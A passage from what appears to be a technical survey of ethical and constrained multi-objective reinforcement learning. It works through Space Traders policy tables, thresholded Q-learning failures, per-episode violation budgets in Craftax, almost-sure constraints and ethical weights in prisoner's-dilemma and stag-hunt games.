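| Back | Indirect | 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| Back | Direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Back | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent must minimise its average time while succeeding in at least 88% of episodes. If the shipment were medicine, the success rate would be an ethical requirement and speed would be the individual reward.

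The return journey happens only if the outward one succeeds, so going out directly and returning indirectly takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 on average. The next table gives the results for all nine policies. The last column shows which are optimal if the designer adds w times the success reward to the time reward.

| Out | Back | Success rate | Average time | Optimal for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1 | 22 | above 90 |
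| Indirect | Direct | 0.9 | 19.9 | never |
| Indirect | Teleport | 0.85 | 12 | never |
| Direct | Indirect | 0.9 | 14.5 | never |
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 12.61 | never |
| Direct | Teleport | 0.765 | 5.5 | never |
| Teleport | Indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 | 67 to 90 |
| Teleport | Direct | 0.765 | 6.715 | never |
| Teleport | Teleport | 0.7225 | 0 | below 67 |

Three policies meet the 88% requirement. The fastest of them is to go out directly and return indirectly.

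### No weight selects the best policy

Teleporting both ways has a combined return of 0.7225w, teleporting out and returning indirectly has 0.85w − 8.5, and taking the indirect route both ways has w − 22. The first two returns are equal when w = 8.5/0.1275 ≈ 67, and the last two are equal when w = 13.5/0.15 = 90.

The policy the designer wants has a combined return of 0.9w − 14.5. It beats taking the indirect route both ways only if w is below 75, and it beats teleporting out and returning indirectly only if w is above 120. No weight satisfies both conditions. The policy comes closest at w = 90, where its return is 1.5 lower than either alternative's.

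As the designer raises the weight, the success rate jumps from 72% to 85% and then to 100%. A weight above 90 meets the requirement, as a large enough weight works in the Public Civility Game, but the average time is then 22 instead of 14.5.

A graph with each policy's success rate on the horizontal axis and minus its average time on the vertical axis shows why no weight selects the wanted policy. Better policies lie further up and to the right. Each weight sets the slope of a line, and the policy it selects is the first one the line touches as it moves in from the upper right. That is always one of the three policies with an entry in the last column, which are the corners of the convex hull. The wanted policy lies 1.5 below the segment joining two of these corners, so the line never touches it first. For the same reason, no weight selects going out directly and teleporting back, although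 no other deterministic policy is at least as good on both success rate and time.

An agent can reach the points on the line between two corners by randomising. Vamplew and colleagues consider a trader that teleports out with probability 0.65, takes the indirect route out with probability 0.35, and always returns indirectly. Its success rate and average time are

0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.9025

0.65 × 8.5 + 0.35 × 22 = 13.225

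This mixture has a higher success rate and a lower average time than the best deterministic policy, and so does any other mixture that takes the indirect outbound route with probability between 1/3 and 4/9. The fastest mixture that meets the 88% requirement takes that route with probability 1/5 and has an average time of 11.2.

The trader only has to randomise at home, which fits the earlier result that a single constraint requires randomness in at most one state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for long-run averages, any point on an edge between two neighbouring undominated corners also requires randomness in at most one state. Fairness can require randomisation too. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a search for fair outcomes can miss the best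 one if it considers only deterministic policies.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that mixtures do better on average but note that many applications need more consistent behaviour.

Chebyshev scalarisation, a non-linear formula, can select the wanted deterministic policy. It measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is perfect success in no time, with a weight of 145 on success and 1 on time, the wanted policy has weighted shortfalls of 0.1 × 145 = 14.5 on success and 14.5 on time. The next best policy's largest weighted shortfall is 19.9.

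That calculation compares whole policies, but a Q-learning agent applies the formula to one action at a time, so the guarantee no longer holds. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested Q-learning with weighted sums and with Chebyshev scalarisation in two small environments, using a grid of weights and ten trials. Each formula's performance depended heavily on the environment, and the agents often lost good policies they had found earlier in training.

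### Thresholded Q-learning picks the wrong pair

The designer could instead build the requirement into how the agent chooses actions. In thresholded Q-learning, the agent keeps separate estimates of success and time. In each state it discards the actions whose expected success is below 0.88 and takes the fastest of the rest.

If the estimates are exact, the agent discards teleporting for the return journey because its success rate of 0.85 is too low. The direct and indirect routes both meet the required success rate, with 0.9 and 1. The direct route is faster (7.9 against 10), so the agent always returns directly.

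At home, the agent now compares three complete trips that all end with a direct return:

| Route out | Success rate | Average time | Passes 0.88? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0.9 | 19.9 | yes |
| Direct | 0.81 | 12.61 | no |
| Teleport | 0.765 | 6.715 | no |

Only the indirect route out meets the required success rate, so the agent goes out indirectly and returns directly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 19.9 time units on average. Going out directly and returning indirectly would have the same success rate and take 5.4 fewer time units on average.

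The mistake occurs on the second planet. If the trader took the direct route out, one trip in ten fails before reaching it. The return journey must then succeed at least 0.88/0.9 = 97.8% of the time to meet the required 88% overall, so only the indirect route is acceptable. If the trader took the indirect route out, no trips fail on the way, and a direct return is good enough. The right action therefore depends on the route out, even though the trader is in the same state either way.

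The Bellman equation cannot represent this because it assumes that the best way to continue from a state is the same however the agent got there. Researchers often try to fix the problem by adding the rewards received so far to the state, but that does not help in Space Traders. The success reward so far is 0 whichever route the trader took. The time so far differs, but it adds the same amount to every option for the return journey, so the agent makes the same choice as before.

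### The right action depends on branches not taken

An example that Vamplew and colleagues take from a 2007 report on planning, by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, shows the problem more clearly. An agent pays 1 to start, and chance then sends it down one of two branches. Each branch offers two plans:

| Branch | Probability | Plan | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | thorough | 50 | 1 |
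| First | 0.2 | cheap | 10 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.8 | thorough | 30 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.8 | do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent must minimize its average cost while succeeding at least 60% of the time overall. The best policy uses the cheap plan in the first branch and the thorough plan in the second. It succeeds 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70% of the time, at an average cost of 1 + 2 + 24 = 27. An agent that applies the 60% threshold inside each branch rejects the cheap plan because that plan succeeds only 50% of the time. This agent's average cost is 35.

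Now suppose the thorough plan in the second branch succeeds only 60% of the time. With the less thorough plan in the first branch, the overall success rate would fall to 58%, so the agent would need the thorough plan there as well. But because nothing in the first branch has changed, a learner that uses only its current state and its own history in the episode cannot tell that it should act differently there.

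*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) restores the Bellman equation by adding a demand to the state. When the agent chooses an action, it also sets a target for each possible next state, and the average of these targets must meet the current demand.

The idea works when Space Traders is solved by hand. The trader leaves home with a required success rate of 0.88. If it goes out directly, the required rate for the return trip rises to 0.978, which only the indirect route meets, and the total time is 14.5. If it goes out indirectly, the required rate stays at 0.88, a direct return meets it, and the total time is 19.9. If it teleports out, the return trip would need a success rate above 1, which is impossible. Choosing the lower total gives the right answer, which is to go out directly and return indirectly.

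McMahan's algorithm rounds the demands to keep their number manageable. It places them on the agent's return and minimises the constrained cost, so rounding can reduce the return slightly but can't break the constraint. For fixed-length episodes with a single constraint, the algorithm finds a deterministic policy within any chosen ε of the best, and its running time grows polynomially with the number of states and 1/ε, if the rewards are not too large. This does not contradict the earlier result that the exact problem is NP-hard, because the policy is only approximately optimal. Unlike Q-learning, the algorithm needs the transition probabilities.

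### Attempts to repair Q-learning

In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) tried several fixes that do not require a model. They trained each agent 20 times for 20,000 episodes and counted how often it finished with the best deterministic policy. They kept the learning rate at 0.01 in some experiments and lowered it steadily to zero in others.

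| Method | Correct runs, constant rate | Correct runs, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure, with an extra state | 0 of 20 | not reported |
| Statistics from other episodes | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics from other episodes, with journey times swapped | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Choosing among whole policies | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

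The first row confirms the calculation above. With a falling learning rate, all 20 runs ended with the indirect route out and the direct route back. The single success at the constant learning rate happened by chance, because the estimates were noisy.

The second method changes the success reward for a failure on either journey from 0 to −1, so the threshold becomes 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The agent also keeps a running total of the average reward for each action it has taken. After a direct outward journey, the total is −0.1. A direct return has an average reward of 0.8, which brings the total to 0.7, below the threshold. An indirect return brings the total to 0.9, so the agent now chooses correctly.

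The repair depends on when the penalty arrives. Ding and colleagues added one state to the direct route, so that the failure came a step after the decision. The agent then reached the second planet with a total of 0, as in the original problem, and none of the 20 runs succeeded. A designer who puts an ethical penalty in the reward could easily face the same difficulty, because harm often appears some time after the action that causes it.

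The third method gives the agent information about other episodes. It estimates how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns on average in episodes that miss that state. The agent uses both estimates when it evaluates an action. This worked in the original problem. But when the researchers swapped the times of the two journeys, so that indirect out and direct back became the best policy, the agent still preferred the opposite order. Its statistics included exploratory actions, which made failures look more common than they would be under its final policy. By the earlier reasoning, plain thresholded Q-learning would find the best policy in this version, but only because its error happens to lead there.

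In the last method, the agent chooses one of the nine complete policies at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. It makes no local decisions, so any error must come from noisy estimates. The method failed in six of 20 runs with the constant learning rate and in none with the falling one. Noise matters so much because the best policy's success rate, 0.9, is only 0.02 above the threshold, and a running average with a learning rate of 0.01 typically strays from the true rate by about that much. In one run, a lucky streak raised the estimated success rate of the policy of going directly both ways from around 0.81 to above 0.88, and the agent briefly ranked it best.

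In ordinary Q-learning, a small error can only make the agent confuse two actions of nearly equal value, whereas with a threshold the same error can admit a much worse action. Lowering the learning rate over time solves that problem, but choosing among whole policies is practical only in tiny environments. Even three actions and ten states give 59,049 policies to compare.

Methods that add past rewards to the state have another drawback. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that the agent must keep receiving rewards after it stops learning, because its policy depends on them. If a robot's rewards come from motion sensors or thermal cameras in the laboratory, it needs similar equipment wherever it works. When the requirement applies to averages, a learned model of the expected rewards can replace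 the equipment. The model works less well for requirements within each episode, because it gives the average reward rather than the reward received in that episode.

### Searching over whole policies

Policy-gradient methods avoid the local choice by adjusting all of a policy's probabilities together to improve its overall return. Their guarantees are strongest when the policy may randomise. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024) note in *Divide and Conquer* that efficient methods reach the global optimum if the objective is a concave function of the expected returns, meaning that a weighted average of two outcomes always scores at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores.

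Even then, the updates need care because a single delivery, with a success rate of either 0 or 1, is a poor guide to whether the average is above 0.88. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the obvious gradient estimate is biased whenever the objective applies a non-linear formula to averages. Researchers correct for this bias with more complicated algorithms, such as ones that update two quantities at different speeds.

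Turning the learned policy into a deterministic one can undo the guarantee. Röpke and colleagues do this by always taking the most probable action, and they acknowledge that it may change the policy. In Space Traders, the best randomised policy teleports out 80% of the time and always returns indirectly. Always taking the most probable action means teleporting out every time, which lowers the success rate to 85%, below the requirement.

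Tercan and Prabhu use a policy gradient for ranked objectives with thresholds, after finding another failure of thresholded Q-learning. In their example, an agent's first priority is to reach the exit of a maze, and its second is to avoid bad squares. It gets a reward for the first objective only at the exit. With discounting, every earlier move is worth less than the threshold, so the agent chooses moves only to reach the exit and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every move meets the threshold because the agent can always reach the exit later, so it has no incentive to go there.

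Their method improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold. Like *LPPG-RL*, it adjusts each update to protect the higher-ranked objectives. They prove that this works for small enough steps if every objective is a smooth, concave function of the policy's parameters, which is rarely true for neural networks. In the maze task, four of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. In a second maze, where avoiding bad squares ranked above speed, seven of ten did.

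Multi-policy methods postpone the choice instead. They store every undominated pair of returns for each state, so the trader keeps all three options for the return journey until it has combined them with the outward routes. It can then compare complete policies at home and pick the right one. Vamplew and colleagues identify two obstacles. The agent has to remember which action in each later state belongs to the policy it picked, and existing algorithms do not always support this when transitions are random. The number of stored pairs also varies from state to state, which makes it hard to replace the table with a neural network.

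Röpke and colleagues avoid storing these sets by solving a series of constrained problems. In each one, a solver looks for a policy that beats a given target on every objective. If it finds one, the algorithm records the policy; otherwise, the algorithm rules out the region above that target. With an exact solver, the algorithm comes within a chosen tolerance of every undominated policy after finitely many rounds. If each objective's range is ten times the tolerance, it needs at most 19 rounds for two objectives and 3,439 for four. Unlike weighted sums, this method can find deterministic policies that lie below the lines between corners.

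But for deterministic policies, the exact solver must solve an NP-hard problem. In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues instead used neural networks, which lack the guarantee. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades fuel against treasure, two of the three versions of their method found every undominated policy in all five runs. Two methods based on weighted sums missed some, by average distances of 5.2 and 28.6. In a mining task designed so that weighted sums would work, those two methods came closer to the full set than any of the three versions (0.42 against 0.54 to 1.11).

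## Violation budgets that must hold in every episode in the game Craftax

The success rate in Space Traders is an average over many trips, so successful trips make up for failed ones. Some ethical requirements do not allow failures to be offset in this way. Ding and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment that balances a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome and not the average.

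Two hypothetical agents both earn 30 per episode from their task. Agent A commits one violation in every episode. Agent B commits ten violations in one episode out of ten and none in the others. Both average one violation per episode, so with an ethical weight of w, the weighted sum of expected returns is 30 − w for both, and no choice of w separates them. A limit on the average number of violations doesn't separate them either, because both agents meet it or both break it.

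### The utility of the average and average utility

To tell the agents apart, a designer has to apply a non-linear formula to each episode before averaging. Suppose the formula scores an episode at its task return if it has at most one violation, and at zero otherwise. Applying the formula to each agent's averages gives the scalarised expected return (SER). Both agents average a return of 30 and one violation, so both score 30. Applying it to each episode and then averaging the scores gives the expected scalarised return (ESR). Agent A still scores 30, but agent B scores 0.9 × 30 = 27.

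The table compares three formulas, where v is the number of violations.

| Formula | SER, agent A | SER, agent B | ESR, agent A | ESR, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 if v is at most 1, otherwise 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 30 if v is 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 30 − v² | 29 | 29 | 29 | 20 |

In the second row, agent B has the higher average utility even though it has the catastrophic episodes. Judging each episode separately is therefore not enough to determine which agent is better. A designer who worries most about the worst episodes needs a formula like the third, which penalises the tenth violation more than the first.

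*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the two criteria lead to the same policies when the formula is linear, and that reinforcement learning researchers have largely neglected the second. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends the utility of the average when returns accumulate across episodes, such as when the same person uses the policy many times.

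### Three dilemmas in Craftax

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley compared the two approaches in August 2026, in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes better tools and tries to stay alive. They set up three dilemmas in which the unethical action was meant to earn more points:

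- In No Killing, each killing of a harmless creature (a cow, bat or snail) is a violation. The agent can grow plants for food instead.
- In Sustainability, each unit of wood beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature more than five squares away is a violation.

They trained agents with four methods. The first subtracts 10 from the game reward for each violation, and some versions also end the episode after the first or fourth. The second multiplies that penalty by a weight between 0.1 and 10. The third is the multiplier method from constrained MDPs, with an average limit of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode. The fourth maximises the average of a utility computed inside each episode:

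u = g(v) × R − cv

Here R is the episode's game return and c is a small penalty per violation. The factor g(v) is close to 1 while the episode is within its budget and close to 0 once it exceeds it. With a budget of one violation, a penalty of 1 and a game return of 34, the utility is 34 with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. The second violation therefore removes almost all of the game return from the utility. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid further violations after it has exceeded the budget, when they would otherwise barely change the utility.

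Singh and colleagues trained agents in 183 runs of a billion steps each, then tested every agent in the same version of the game, which counts violations but does not penalise them or end the episode when they occur. They counted the creatures that died rather than relying on Craftax's achievement flags, which record only the first kill of each type in an episode and would have hidden the worst episodes.

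### The same averages with different worst episodes

All four methods lie on the same curve when average return is plotted against average violations, as the theory predicts. Both averages are linear in the occupancies, so no policy can lie beyond the convex hull that weighted sums trace out. If a method had appeared to beat the weighted sums on this graph, poor tuning would have been the likely cause.

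The methods also lost similar amounts of reward by complying. In No Killing, an agent with no ethical term earned 37.1 points and killed harmless creatures in nearly every episode. Every method lost between 5.2 and 6.2 points, or about 16%, when it brought violations close to zero. With a budget of one violation, the per-episode method lost 2.9 points and the multiplier method lost 2.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

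The methods differ in how they spread violations across episodes. The next table compares three agents with similar returns in No Killing, over about 2,400 test episodes each.

| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Multiplier, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
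| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last row overstates the advantage of the per-episode method. The weighted-sum agent earned a higher return and had nearly twice the violation rate (0.0030 against 0.0017), so some of its bad episodes reflect more killing overall. The multiplier agent is a fairer comparison because its return and violation rate almost match those of the per-episode agent. In that comparison, the difference in the last row is statistically significant but small. The multiplier method was also trained only to keep the average low, not to keep each episode to one violation.

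In Sustainability the gap was wider. At an average return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes and the multiplier agent in 55%. In their worst tenth of episodes, they averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations respectively. But one training run collapsed, and one of the weighted sums did better on the averages. The penalty of 1 per violation was also close to the 1.1 or so points that a violation earned, so the agent had little reason to use its budget. Proportional Force turned out not to be a dilemma, because even the agent with no ethical term hardly ever attacked from a distance.

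The per-episode agent also saw its running totals of reward and violations. To check whether this explained the result, Singh and colleagues gave the same totals to agents trained on a weighted sum. One such agent, with a return of 32.5, averaged 1.12 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 1.18 for an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a return of 32.9. The extra information made little difference by itself, which suggests that the result came from the objective, although both agents had lower returns than the per-episode agent's 34.2.

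A larger budget didn't increase the return, which was 34.2 with a budget of one violation, 34.0 with two and 33.2 with four. The average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. Most of the benefit of killing seems to come from the first creature.

In another variant, a small neural network learned the utility from pairs of episodes ranked by the researchers' own rule. In Proportional Force, no episode in the training data had more than one violation, and the network misjudged episodes with more. For a return of 40, it scored an episode with three violations higher (−21.9) than an episode with one (−26.2). An agent trained on this utility lost about 1.5 points of return and was no safer.

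The study uses one game and three runs per setting, so the margins of error are wide. The per-episode method still exceeded its budget in 0.4% of episodes in the dilemma where it did best.

### Running totals make the problem Markov again

With a budget of one violation, the agent may kill a cow only if it has not already killed something. The problem is therefore not an ordinary MDP unless the state includes that information.

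A two-step example from Vamplew and Foale shows how much remembering past rewards can matter. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and in the second the agent chooses between the same two rewards. The utility is the smaller of the two totals, so the agent should choose the reward it did not get the first time. An agent that remembers its first reward always scores 4, while one that sees only the current state chooses wrong half the time and averages 2.

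The remedy is to add the running totals to the state. The next total depends only on the current total and the latest reward, so the enlarged problem has the Markov property. The designer still has to turn the utility of a whole episode into a reward for each step. Singh and colleagues do this by paying the agent the change in utility. If G is the vector of running totals, the reward at step t is

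u(G after step t) − u(G before step t)

Without discounting, these rewards telescope to the utility of the final totals, because the utility of zero totals is zero here. Suppose the agent has earned 20 points and killed one creature, and a second kill would earn 2.5 points. The second kill would lower the utility from 18.95 to −1.94, so its reward would be about −21. If the totals take finitely many values and episodes have a fixed maximum length, the enlarged problem is an ordinary finite MDP and the usual guarantees apply, though not to the neural networks in the Craftax study.

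The rewards have the form of potential-based shaping with u as the potential, but the opposite effect. Shaping sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, whereas here the final potential is the utility of the episode, which the agent should maximise. If the designer set the final potential to zero, every policy would receive a total reward of zero and the agent would have nothing to learn. The increments also replace the individual reward instead of adding to it.

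With discounting, the rewards no longer sum exactly to the episode's utility. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for 100 steps and then commits a violation that reduces the utility of the whole episode to zero. Without discounting, the rewards are 100 and then −100, which cancel. With γ = 0.99, the 100 points are worth 63.4 and the later loss only 36.6, so the agent gets a return of 26.8 for an episode with no utility. Singh and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their main runs and repeated some without discounting. Discounting lowered the return in No Killing by about 3 points without changing compliance, but improved the results in Sustainability.

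### Which utilities survive discounting

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, worked out when an exact version exists. They divide the running total by γ after every step, which cancels the effect of discounting on later rewards. If f is the utility and c is this adjusted total, the reward is

α f(next c) − f(current c) + (1 − α) f(0)

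An ordinary agent with discount factor α then maximises the average utility, provided that

f(γc) = α f(c) + (1 − α) f(0)

for every total c. A utility that charges in proportion to the shortfall below a target meets this condition with α = γ, because shrinking the shortfall by a factor γ shrinks the charge by the same factor. The gated utility in the Craftax study does not. Without discounting, α is 1 and the condition always holds, so the method covers essentially any utility in tasks of limited length.

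Endless tasks with discounting also need a utility without sudden jumps. In a counterexample by Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent can take an action that earns 1 and ends the episode, or wait and earn nothing. The utility is 1 if the discounted return is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the first action is helping somebody, waiting one more step never lowers the best achievable utility, because the agent can still help later. An algorithm that picks any action with the highest value may therefore wait at every step and never help, a problem that a deadline removes.

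The agent still needs its running totals after training, and a learned model of the rewards can be a poor substitute. Vamplew and Foale show this by adding a safe option, which always gives totals of (3, 3), to their two-step example. The model predicts the average first reward, (2, 2), whichever reward the agent received, so the policy that scored 4 in training averages 2 when it uses the model. An agent that trains with the model from the start picks the safe option and scores 3.

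### Constraints on the distribution of costs

Average utility can also serve as a constraint. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) limits the expected excess, which is the average amount by which an episode's cost goes over its budget. With a budget of one violation, the expected excess is 0 for agent A and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for agent B, so this constraint distinguishes them.

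They put the running cost in the state and adjust a multiplier during training. The table shows results for a simulated car with a cost budget of 25, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Some agents trained only with this budget, while others trained with budgets drawn at random between 0 and 30 so that the designer could choose the budget after training.

| Constraint | Training budgets | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
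|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | one | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Expected excess | one | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Average cost | many | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Expected excess | many | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

Every agent kept its average cost below 25, but with the ordinary constraint about a third of episodes exceeded that limit. When the agent trained with a single budget, the stricter constraint nearly eliminated these episodes but lowered return by 6.7 points. In Craftax, the per-episode budget seemed to cause no extra loss of return, but that comparison matched agents with similar average violations, whereas here the average cost also fell from 21.1 to 2.9.

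The theory of these constraints is incomplete. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that dynamic programming can find the best policy for a fixed multiplier, but Moghimi and Ávila Pires leave open what is guaranteed when the multiplier changes during training. One difficulty is that the usual condition for ruling out a duality gap requires a policy whose expected excess is strictly below the limit. No such policy exists when the limit is zero, because the expected excess can't be negative. In practice, Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small positive excess.

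### What a limit with probability one requires

If the utility is finite, the agent may still risk exceeding its violation budget. In the Craftax example, a second violation lowers the utility by about 35, so an action with a 1% chance of causing one lowers the expected utility by about 0.35. The agent should take that action if the expected gain is larger. Some designers want an almost-sure limit, which the agent respects with probability one.

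Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give a minimal example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between going left and going right. Going left earns a reward of 1 and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If the limit is five units of damage, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. An agent without memory can respect the limit only by going right immediately, which earns nothing.

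With a limit of five units on average damage, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage exceeds five units in (5/6)⁶, or 33%, of episodes, and exceeds ten units in 13%. Adding the remaining budget to the state prevents these overruns, because the policy can then go left if any budget remains and right otherwise.

This policy does not randomise. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves that an optimal policy never needs to randomise when the limit must hold at every moment. If a randomised policy never breaks the limit, none of the actions it could take would break it, so the agent can always take the most valuable of them. The ethical objection to deciding at random how to treat people therefore doesn't arise with this kind of duty.

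But optimal policies can be harder to compute under almost-sure limits. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem, which is choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. The best return can also jump when the budget changes slightly. If the only useful action earns a reward of 10 and uses 1 unit of the budget, lowering the budget from 1 to 0.999 lowers the best return from 10 to 0. Counting violations avoids most of the difficulty, because a budget of five only adds a counter with six possible values to the state.

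The agent also needs a reason to stay within the budget. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) includes the remaining budget in the state and, in theory, imposes an infinite penalty once it runs out. The paper proves that this gives the best policy that respects the limit, if any policy can respect it at a finite task cost. Training with an infinite penalty is impossible, so the paper uses a large finite one. The Bellman equation holds for every finite penalty, and the optimal values approach those of the infinite version as the penalty grows. If the enlarged state space is finite, the theorem on ethical weights from the Public Civility Game also applies, and some finite penalty is enough.

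In a double pendulum test, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with very high safety costs. Some of these episodes reappeared at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. In a harder navigation task, a few episodes still broke the limit. Testing can't confirm that the limit holds in every episode. Sootla and colleagues ran 100 test episodes for each of five trained agents, and even 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. The method also does not prevent violations during training.

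Whether an agent can stay within a given budget depends on which outcomes are possible, however improbable. Castellano and colleagues compute the smallest sufficient budget for each action. They find the worst possible next state and take the smallest budget that suffices from there, plus one if the move there might do damage. The calculation does not use probabilities, but the designer must know every possible transition. With 100 states, four actions and no possible transition rarer than one in 1,000, their formula requires about 14,300 samples of each action in each state to find all the transitions with 95% confidence. If the rarest transition has a one in a million chance, the number rises to 14.3 million.

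If every manoeuvre by a driverless taxi could injure somebody, the smallest sufficient budget for a trip is the number of manoeuvres in it.

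## Ethical rewards when several agents learn at once

In the Public Civility Game, one agent learns and the other follows a fixed routine. The learner can therefore treat the other agent as part of the environment, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. If both agents learned, each would face transition probabilities and rewards that shift whenever the other changes its policy. The single-agent theorems assume that these stay fixed, so they would not apply to either agent, with or without an ethical term.

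### Equilibrium takes the place of the optimum

The standard model for several learners is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It has states like an MDP, but all the agents act at once, and each agent's reward and the next state depend on everyone's actions. If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy in that MDP is a best response to the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest.

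Reaching an equilibrium is a weaker guarantee than reaching an optimum. All optimal policies of an MDP have the same value, and at least one is deterministic. A game, however, can have several equilibria with very different returns, and in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, every equilibrium requires randomness. Agents that run Q-learning independently may not even reach an equilibrium.

### A prisoner's dilemma with an ethical weight

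In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Without an ethical term, each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would get more if they both cooperated.

Suppose the designer adds w times the other agent's payoff to each agent's reward. An agent's combined reward is then:

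| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w is more than 5, which requires w above 2/3. Against a defector, it is better if 5w is more than 1 + w, which requires only w above 1/4. There are therefore three cases:

| Ethical weight | Equilibria without randomising | Individual payoffs |
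|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | both defect | 1 and 1 |
| 1/4 to 2/3 | one cooperates and the other defects | 0 and 5 |
| above 2/3 | both cooperate | 3 and 3 |

In the middle case, each agent gives the other's payoff enough weight to make it cooperate with a defector, but too little to stop it exploiting a cooperator. The exploited agent gets 0, less than it would get with no ethical term. A designer who watched only the sum of the payoffs would miss this, because the sum rises from 2 to 5 to 6 as the weight increases. This range also has an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. At w = 0.5, each cooperates with probability 2/3, so one exploits the other in four plays out of nine.

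If only one agent has the ethical term, increasing the term's weight does not produce mutual cooperation, because the selfish agent always defects. The other agent cooperates at any weight above 1/4.

The middle case depends on the payoffs. If exploiting a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5, both thresholds would be 1/3, and the agents would switch directly from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Game theorists use a closely related threshold, the "selfishness level", to measure how strongly a game rewards self-interest. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) uses it to derive conditions under which social dilemmas can be resolved, and takes a first step towards extending it to stochastic games.

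### Shaping keeps the equilibria but can change which one agents learn

Potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policies of an MDP, also leaves the set of Nash equilibria of a game unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* for any number of agents, whether or not their interests conflict. Each agent may have its own potential, provided that it depends only on the state and is zero wherever the game ends. They also prove a converse like the single-agent one, that any extra rewards without the potential form change the equilibrium in at least one game.

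The first result follows from the single-agent theorem. When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary MDP, so potential-based shaping does not change its best responses. Such shaping therefore cannot make agents cooperate in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

In a game with several equilibria, however, a potential may affect which one the agents learn. In the stag hunt, for example, each agent gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose the agents play repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, and the state records their last moves. Always cooperating and always defecting are both equilibria, worth 50 and 20 to each agent.

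Suppose two Q-learning agents have only ever defected together, so they value defecting at 20, and then both happen to cooperate. With a step size of 1 and a table that started at zero, each now values cooperating at 5 and defects the next time it is in the same state. If the designer gives the state after mutual cooperation a potential of 20, cooperating earns an extra 0.9 × 20 = 18. Each agent then values cooperating at 23 and tries it again.

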